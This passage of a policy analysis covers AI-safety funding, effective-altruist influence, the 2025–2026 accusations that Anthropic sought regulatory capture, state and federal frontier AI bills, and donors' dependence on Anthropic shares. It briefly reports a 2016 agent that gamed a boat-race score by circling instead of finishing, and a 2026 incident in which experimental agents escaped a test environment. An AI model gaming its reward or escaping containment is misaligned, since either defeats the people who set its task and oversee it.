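Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on fairness and accountability, had "unusual success" in getting governments' attention, and that most national AI strategies discuss its concerns at length. Siméon Campos runs a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the strategies are public and can be checked. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction distract the public. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read such stories worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, not how committees set their agendas, and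 they can't show what a Senate office would have done with a different fellow.

The better complaint is that funding was unequal. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on extreme risks from AI. A labour group with a good proposal on workplace surveillance had no comparable donor to pay for a specialist in Heinrich's office. Open Philanthropy may have taken nothing from that group, but its money gave its own concerns a better hearing than they would otherwise have had, as it was intended to.

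### The scale of the money

Donor-funded policy work was much smaller than the technology industry's lobbying but much larger than lobbying by the specialist AI developers. The lobbying figures below cover only the federal government.

| Spending | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND for AI and other emerging technology | $16 million | 2023 |
| Horizon's expenses in its largest year on file | $5.2 million | By 2024 |
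| Lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Lobbying by Meta | More than $24 million | 2024 |
| Lobbying by OpenAI | $1.8 million | 2024 |
| Lobbying by Anthropic | $0.7 million | 2024 |

Horizon's figure comes from tax filings that Grantable compiled, and the five companies' total comes from Lazzaro. The RAND gifts and one year of Horizon's spending add up to about $21 million. That is less than a third of what the five companies spent on lobbying in a year, but more than eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent together in 2024.

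The comparison is rough because the five companies also lobbied on taxes, antitrust and other issues besides AI, and RAND could spread its gifts over several years and subjects. Lobbying reports also leave out what companies pay think tanks, universities and trade associations. American tax law effectively bars private foundations from funding lobbying, so donors like Good Ventures pay for research, training and salaries instead. That may get them more for their money, since a fellow on $105,000 a year already works with a senator's staff, while a lobbyist has to ask them for a meeting.

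In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

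## 2025 and 2026: the accusation that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

In 2023 Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng accused several large AI developers of using fear to get rules that would protect them. From October 2025 the Trump administration made the same accusation against Anthropic, the developer with the closest ties to effective altruism. By then the accusation could be tested against actual rules, because California had just passed a law on the most advanced models. New York followed in December, and in 2026 members of Congress introduced a federal bill and Anthropic circulated its own draft. Most of these rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's draft comes closest to an attempt at capture, but it would have weakened regulation, and AI safety advocates attacked it.

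### From an essay about fear to a "DMV for AI"

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors. His proposals were mild. He wanted developers to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, but he did not ask for licences.

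David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, answered on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, widened the charge to effective altruists and safety groups in general, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

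Clark's fear predates Anthropic by more than four years. In December 2016, he and Dario Amodei published a video of an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because that earned more points. Sincere people can still serve a company's interests, as Bruce Yandle's Baptists served the bootleggers, but "fear-mongering" implies that Clark and Amodei don't believe their warnings.

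"Principally responsible" is an exaggeration too. A draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 similarly blamed "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, deals with discrimination by automated systems in areas like hiring and lending, which has little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe.

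By March 2026 Sacks had conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but MRC Free Speech America quotes him as saying the company's policies were still a form of capture because they would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". That claim is about the policies' effects, so it would not establish capture on Daniel Carpenter's test, but a rule that kept out all new competitors would be a serious problem even if it did not count as capture.

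Sacks's phrase "permissioning regime" fairly described Anthropic's position on chips, because Anthropic supports export controls. It was wrong about models at the time, since the California law Anthropic had backed requires disclosure but not permission. In June 2026 Anthropic moved somewhat closer to his description by proposing that governments be able to stop dangerous models.

The argument resumed in August, when Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks then compared any AI agency to the DMV, the state offices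 where Americans get their driving licences, and predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval while China carried on with no such queues.

### Anthropic's replies

Amodei published his first full reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, on 21 October 2025. Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that "we can't wait for Congress to act". The company had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal rules in exchange, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He denied that Anthropic wanted to hurt start-ups, saying that tens of thousands of them were its customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

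This answers only part of the accusation. Anthropic earns money from start-ups that pay for its model but might lose customers to start-ups that train their own, so it could want many of the first kind and few of the second. Amodei's better argument was that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

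In August 2026 he claimed more generally that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He thought it was too simple to see all regulation as capture, as Silicon Valley libertarians tended to, or as a limit on corporate power, as people elsewhere did. He wrote that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

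Kahn took Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow food safety and labour rules. He admitted that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but said there is still plenty of competition. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because opening a restaurant doesn't take a billion dollars. But that expense is the main obstacle for a new AI developer, and it would remain even if there were no AI laws. Amodei himself said that the computing power AI requires tends to concentrate economic power.

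### Who the rules cover

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic was the only major developer to back the bill, according to Nolan.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

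The federal FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House sent it to two committees that day.

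Also in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals that it later turned into its draft bill. The table compares the framework with the three measures. The FRONTIER Act's figures come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Measure | Who has the main duties | What smaller developers of such models must do | Largest ordinary fine |
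|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same thresholds | Little | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation per day |
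| FRONTIER Act, top tier | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The duties of the lower tiers | $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations, plus either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending | Nothing | Rises with worldwide revenue |

A start-up with $20 million in sales that builds its product on another company's model has no duties under any of these laws. Most AI start-ups fit this description, so Sacks's claim that the laws Anthropic favours damage the "startup ecosystem" is wrong about who has to comply. Amodei also exaggerated slightly when he wrote that SB 53 applies only to the very largest companies, because a smaller company that trains a big enough model still has some reporting duties.

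A new laboratory that has raised billions but sold almost nothing is a better example for Sacks. Suppose it spends $2 billion a year on research and has trained a very large model. It would have light duties under SB 53. It would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier until its revenue over three years passed $50 million, after which it would need an annual outside audit. Under Anthropic's framework, its research spending would subject it to all the duties from the start. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", meaning $500 million in revenue, but a well-funded startup could much more easily meet the threshold for research spending.

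Even so, these rules would hardly keep such a company out of the market. Spending $5 million a year on compliance would add 0.25% to its research budget. The biggest company would still have an advantage, because the same sum is 1% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million and less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026.

Fines could be a greater burden. A company at the bottom of the middle tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) might have earned $50 million in three years, and it could owe that much after 50 days of a single violation. The bill's definition of a frontier model also counts the original training run when someone modifies an existing model, so a small company that adapts a very large open model might have to find out whether the law treats it as a frontier developer. However, the bill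 lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds and exempt more companies, but not lower the thresholds.

Anthropic's preferences on thresholds have shifted. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which Anthropic published before California passed SB 53, gave $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending as examples of possible cutoffs. California chose a revenue cutoff of $500 million and no spending test, so SB 53 exempts more small developers than Anthropic's example would have.

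Anthropic probably gains something from these laws, as it might have from SB 1047, because it already did much of what they require. But the companies at a disadvantage would be developers like Meta and xAI, which can afford lawyers, and the public gets information it would not otherwise have. Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint, much like the one they had about SB 1047. Anthropic's framework would let an agency order a company to restrict access to a dangerous model after release. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but the framework doesn't explain how this power would apply to them.

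The framework also stops short of a permissioning regime. Under one of its main options, a company that had done its tests would not have to wait for approval. An agency would review the reports that developers and outside evaluators publish. It could seek fines or stop a company from releasing more models if the company had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or released a model that the reports showed to be a significant catastrophic risk.

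### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework.

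The draft departed from the framework on several important points. The framework warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluators, and suggested licences, ratings and pooled funding to prevent it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the leaked draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome audits".

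The draft also made it hard to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend one for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the developer could then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says the judge would sit in Washington. The court would not defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

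Safety advocates objected most to the draft's preemption of state laws. It would have overridden the frontier provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but not child safety laws. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but it offers stronger federal powers in return. Anthropic's draft went further and would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change with the technology.

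The same dispute had already come up over the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause in that draft, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three state frontier laws. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the Act the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written" because of how much state law it would remove. Anthropic took a similar position in its framework, saying that Congress should not override the states unless federal law met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures, a standard by which Anthropic should have opposed its own draft.

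Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. The company would revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough". He defended the role of the courts, saying the power to halt a model is "substantial" and open to abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied and thought Anthropic had chosen "to prioritize their business interests".

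Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary use of such a power. In June 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months. Hashim accepts this as the likely origin of the draft but considers it a poor excuse, because a court could protect Anthropic from a vindictive official just as well if the government could act first and had to justify itself within weeks.

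The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic has sought rules that suit itself, but it is evidence against Sacks's theory. Anthropic proposed a cheap audit, whereas a company trying to shut out competitors would want one that small rivals could not afford. The draft looks more like Carpenter's corrosive capture, which weakens regulation. This is still only an attempt at capture, because Congress has not passed the bill and Anthropic promised to change it. The draft also had some strong parts, and Hashim prefers its provisions on company security and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

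Amodei later replied to Calvin directly. In the reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic made mistakes but argues that its costly choices in favour of safety outweigh them. He also writes that the company "argued for a stronger version" of SB 53 than the one California passed. If so, Anthropic asked for stricter state rules in 2025 and for a weaker federal replacement a year later.

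### Company money, donor money and the accusers' interests

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. A private foundation such as Good Ventures cannot legally give to an election campaign, although Dustin Moskovitz can do so personally and has been a large donor to Democrats. Anthropic's political spending and the foundation's grants may each deserve criticism, but critics who add them together are combining a company's attempt to elect friendly lawmakers with a charity's spending on research and training, which different people decided on under different laws.

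The opposing committee, Leading the Future, has had much more to spend. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, over six times Anthropic's gift. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave with his wife. Another backer is Joe Lonsdale, whose family fund also supports the Horizon fellowships. The committee wants a single national policy and opposes strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman's gifts, like Moskovitz's, are personal, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI decided as a company.

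Marc Andreessen, who had warned of "bootleggers" in 2023, was now helping to fund one of the largest campaigns in the field. The AI companies his firm invests in could save money if regulation stayed light. In November 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among Sacks's investments. He disputed the suggestion that his policies served them. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic with a one-word post, runs a competing developer. Sacks and his allies would have to disclose these interests under any standard they apply to Moskovitz, though the interests don't make the accusation false.

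Anthropic's defenders also had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" in October 2025, said in the same exchange that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's political donations and did not address his argument. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation money is also tied to Anthropic's share price.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. The subpoenas gave it a legal way to look for hidden links between these critics and their funders. That October, NBC News counted at least seven such nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

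Calvin wrote on X on 10 October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company sought his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had sponsored, and information about any connection with Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded details of his funding and of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Both groups denied taking money from Musk.

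OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. This is a fair explanation for asking about Musk but a poor one for asking about a California safety bill that had nothing to do with his lawsuit. The Midas Project also had not filed a brief. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

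The subpoenas make it harder to treat OpenAI and the safety groups as allies. If donors had used grants to give the developers control over OpenAI's critics, OpenAI would hardly have needed subpoenas to find out who funded those critics. The responses that have become public do not show secret funding from Musk or a funder giving orders.

### The September 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration's criticism moved from Anthropic to effective altruism as a whole. Forlini reports that the Defense Department's slogan appeared soon after Altman and Amodei both warned about the pace of AI, and that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Pete Hegseth had earlier accused Anthropic and effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military into submission.

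Some of the officials' claims about the movement's politics have a basis. Krishnan had linked it to the left, and about 70% of respondents in a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. But Altman has no comparable ties to the movement, and his warnings are hard to attribute to it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An ideology with a few thousand committed followers may have helped spread that fear, but it cannot be the only cause.

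The administration had its own reasons to keep the issue off the agenda. Officials worried about losing ground to China, and a slowdown could have lowered the price of the AI shares that were supporting the stock market. Forlini suggests that attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit a broader public concern before it led to legislation.

### What the network maps document

Several writers have tried to prove the administration's case by tracing who funds and employs whom. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has done the most work, compiles grants from donors' public databases and links them to the groups that warn about AI. Her maps are useful because newspaper readers often cannot tell that three experts quoted in an article have the same funder. She has also written about campaigners who tested which words for the danger frightened people most. Such testing is evidence of deliberate persuasion,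 which is normal in politics but fits poorly with the movement's claims to be especially careful about truth.

Fox News took a similar approach in September 2026. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) connects Coefficient Giving's plans for a $1 billion AI programme to a campaign that critics call "coordinated". Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's grantmaker, openly supports AI regulation. The size of its budget shows how much it wants to influence policy, but a donor can fund 50 like-minded groups without telling any of them what to say or when.

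The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most specific accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit a security incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment. Two days later Ted Lieu introduced a bill requiring a way to shut AI systems down, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it.

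Wang reports that Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. Hedley was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. His colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, Anthropic's main beneficiary. Wang also lists Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode's supporters.

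These facts show that effective altruists and people close to them organised the letter. The letter named both nonprofits, so this was no secret. Wang wrongly treats each connection as a sign that someone else was directing the organisers. Hedley joined Longview more than a year after FTX collapsed, so the FTX grant shows nothing about his motives in 2026. Adler's donation shows that he and Anthropic wanted some of the same candidates to win.

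The dates don't support the allegation either. Hashim reports that Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft in June, a month before the disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have inspired the draft. Lieu did respond to the incident, as he said in his press release. Legislators often hurry to introduce a bill after an accident, and advocates often have a proposal ready for them.

Wang adds that Anthropic ranks as the largest source of Obernolte's campaign money and the second largest of Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings combine donations from a company's political committee, its employees and their families. Wang's point is still fair, because Obernolte wrote a bill that would govern Anthropic. But he proposed tougher federal powers than Anthropic did in its own draft three months later, so if the donations were meant to buy a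 favourable bill, they had little success.

### Evidence that would show coordination

Political allies routinely coordinate. Anthropic and Encode, for example, both campaigned for SB 53 and probably discussed tactics. The accusation against effective altruists is more serious because it implies that donors or Anthropic secretly direct groups that present themselves as independent. Documents could prove this if they showed that a grant required the recipient to support a particular bill, that a funder threatened to withhold a group's next grant unless it changed its position, or that Anthropic gave several nonprofits the same text to publish as their own. A shared schedule for releasing reports, letters and bills after the Hugging Face incident would support Wang's version.

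None of the maps contains a document of this kind. They show that many of the groups have the same donors, that people move between the groups and that their opinions are similar. These links give a donor the opportunity to coordinate and are a good reason to ask the groups for their grant agreements. A congressional committee could also subpoena the messages, which a newspaper cannot do.

In the meantime, the best available test is how the groups behave when their interests differ from Anthropic's, as they did over the leaked bill. Transformer, which Hashim edits and Coefficient Giving mostly funds, attacked the draft three days after Politico published it. Encode had helped organise a letter that Anthropic employees signed in July, and in October its general counsel led the campaign against Anthropic's bill.

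## 2025 and 2026: when donors and watchdogs depend on AI company shares

Encode and Transformer both criticised Anthropic's draft bill, although each had support from a donor who had invested in the company. Such donors became much richer on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Much of the money for AI safety now depends on Anthropic's share price, so some of the people who fund its watchdogs lose money when the company does badly. Outsiders can only estimate how large this dependence is. There is much less evidence that the dependence has softened what the watchdogs publish. METR, the evaluator accused of being on Anthropic's payroll, published two unwelcome assessments of the company in the month of the listing.

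### How large the Moskovitz stake is

Two figures circulate for the value of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic shares, and neither comes from a disclosure. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written profile, puts the stake that the couple moved into a nonprofit in 2025 at $500 million. Kevin Bass used the same figure and claimed that the stake was worth more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

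A value of $7.7 billion in the summer of 2026 is plausible, but only if the original $500 million is right. A funding round in March 2025 valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so $500 million was about 0.8% of the company. That percentage was worth $3.1 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, and $12.2 billion at the listing in November. If the new shares Anthropic issued in later fundraising cut the couple's percentage by a fifth, their stake was worth just under $10 billion at the listing.

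If Good Ventures' foundation holds the shares, its tax return for 2025 should show them, because American private foundations must list their investments on public returns. Other kinds of nonprofit can report investments in broad categories. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, calls the nonprofit that received the shares "undisclosed", so Bass had no confirmation that it was Good Ventures. The type of nonprofit also matters because a private foundation must give away roughly 5% of its investments each year and may not lobby, whereas a social welfare organisation has no minimum and may lobby without limit.

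The stake's share of the couple's total resources is even less certain. Transformer put Moskovitz's wealth at roughly $10 billion in March 2026, and Longterm Wiki gives about $17 billion for 2025. If a $10 billion stake is added to either figure, it makes up between a third and a half of the total. The true share is probably lower, because Good Ventures has other investments that neither estimate includes.

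A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the couple moved the shares to avoid profiting personally. The tax rules make this easier to believe. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that a donor who gives shares after a listing can deduct their full market value and avoids tax on the gain. A gift of unlisted shares to a private foundation usually lets the donor deduct only what they paid. If a private foundation received the shares, the couple would have got a far bigger deduction by waiting until November 2026.

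### What would happen to grants if the shares halved

Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported in his annual letter that the grantmaker directed over $1 billion in 2025. More than $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which leaves roughly $800 million from Good Ventures.

Suppose a donor has $20 billion set aside for charity and gives away 5% a year, which comes to $1 billion. If half the money is in Anthropic shares and their price halves, the total falls to $15 billion and the yearly grants fall to $750 million. The table shows the same calculation for other proportions.

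| Share of assets in Anthropic | Grants before the fall | Grants after the shares halve | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 million | $950 million | 5% |
| 25% | $1,000 million | $875 million | 12.5% |
| 50% | $1,000 million | $750 million | 25% |
| 75% | $1,000 million | $625 million | 37.5% |

The donor could keep grants at $1 billion for a while by raising the payout to 6.7% of the remaining $15 billion. But a collapse in Anthropic's share price would probably hurt other technology shares too. If the other half of the money lost 20% at the same time, the total would be $13 billion and grants would fall by 35%, to $650 million.

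According to BusinessDay's *The money is changing*, Berger expects Coefficient Giving's annual giving to rise by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, to about $2.25 billion. A 25% cut from that level would leave $1.7 billion, still well above what it gave in 2025. A fall in Anthropic's shares would therefore be more dangerous for groups that had hired staff in expectation of the growth than for the field as a whole.

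Grantees can lose funding even when the market doesn't fall. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a few causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. A group that worked only on one of those causes could lose most of its budget.

### The listing and the new donors

Anthropic's founders will soon have far more to give than Moskovitz and Tuna. Pollard estimates that the seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are worth $112 billion. That is about three times Transformer's estimate from March. Anthropic's valuation had roughly quadrupled between the two estimates, so either the founders' percentage stakes had shrunk or the earlier estimate of them was too high. If the pledges were equal, each founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. Even the part they keep gives them a strong interest in the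 share price.

Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that roughly half take part in the company's donation-matching programme and that early hires could have each dollar they gave matched with three more. An early employee who donated $1 million in shares could send $4 million to charity. Anthropic pays its part in Class N shares, which give charities a financial stake in the company but normally no vote. Most of this money will take time to arrive because many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

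Anthropic encouraged this generosity from early on. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) describes a former employee who was asked at his job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity, and was unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer. Stock, a philosopher, suspects that a utilitarian can easily persuade himself that what benefits him is also good for the world. Her warning applies to an employee who believes that Anthropic's success will pay for malaria nets and AI safety. He has both a selfish and a moral reason to want a higher share price, and giving the money away strengthens the moral reason.

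These donors could make AI safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz, but they might also tie the field more closely to Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the grantmaker "a favorite of Anthropic executives". It also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Her forecast of $37 billion a year in extra giving assumes that donors spend 10% of those assets annually, about twice the legal minimum for foundations. Stan concludes from such forecasts that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is true of groups that budget around the new money, but a nonprofit can still refuse it.

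### The Public Benefit Fund and its ban on politics

Anthropic also plans to give as a company. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could take the fund to 7% of the company, or about $158 billion. Spending 5% of the initial $75 billion each year would come to $3.75 billion, over three times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

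Anthropic will wholly own the fund, a limited liability company, and so will keep control of the money. A charity that accepts money from the fund will in effect have Anthropic as its donor, and will therefore have reasons to be tactful about the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint its board.

Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise does not cover the company's other spending, such as its $20 million gift to Public First Action, or its employees' personal donations. Transformer counted $401,250 in employee donations to campaigns supporting four candidates. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a gift from Dario Amodei.

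The ban also doesn't cover policy research, congressional fellowships, journalism or safety testing, which are not lobbying under American law but have caused most of the controversy over effective altruist donors. If the fund pays for any of these, critics will have a much simpler case against Anthropic than they have made against Moskovitz, because the developer itself will be the donor. A rule against funding anyone who evaluates, regulates or reports on AI developers would close most of this gap.

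### Karnofsky's job at Anthropic

Fortune (2025) reported in February that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. If Anthropic's founders hold equal shares, he and his wife, Daniela Amodei, would keep about $4 billion after she fulfils her pledge.

At Anthropic, Karnofsky led the development of the new Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, which it announced in February 2026. The policy recommends that large developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself pointed out the difficulty that many of Anthropic's employees belong to the same social circles as the reviewers and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

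Such a nonprofit might own no Anthropic shares but still hope for $5 million from people who do. That hope may or may not count as a financial interest, depending on how strictly Anthropic interprets its rule. A strict version would bar reviewers from accepting gifts from Anthropic's current employees and, for several years, from former employees who still hold shares.

Others have followed Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), where he spoke only for himself but disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they give a grantmaker who hopes to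 work at Anthropic one day a reason not to offend it. That reason disappears only if grantmakers stop wanting these jobs or have to wait before taking them.

### Where a shareholder and a safety funder want different things

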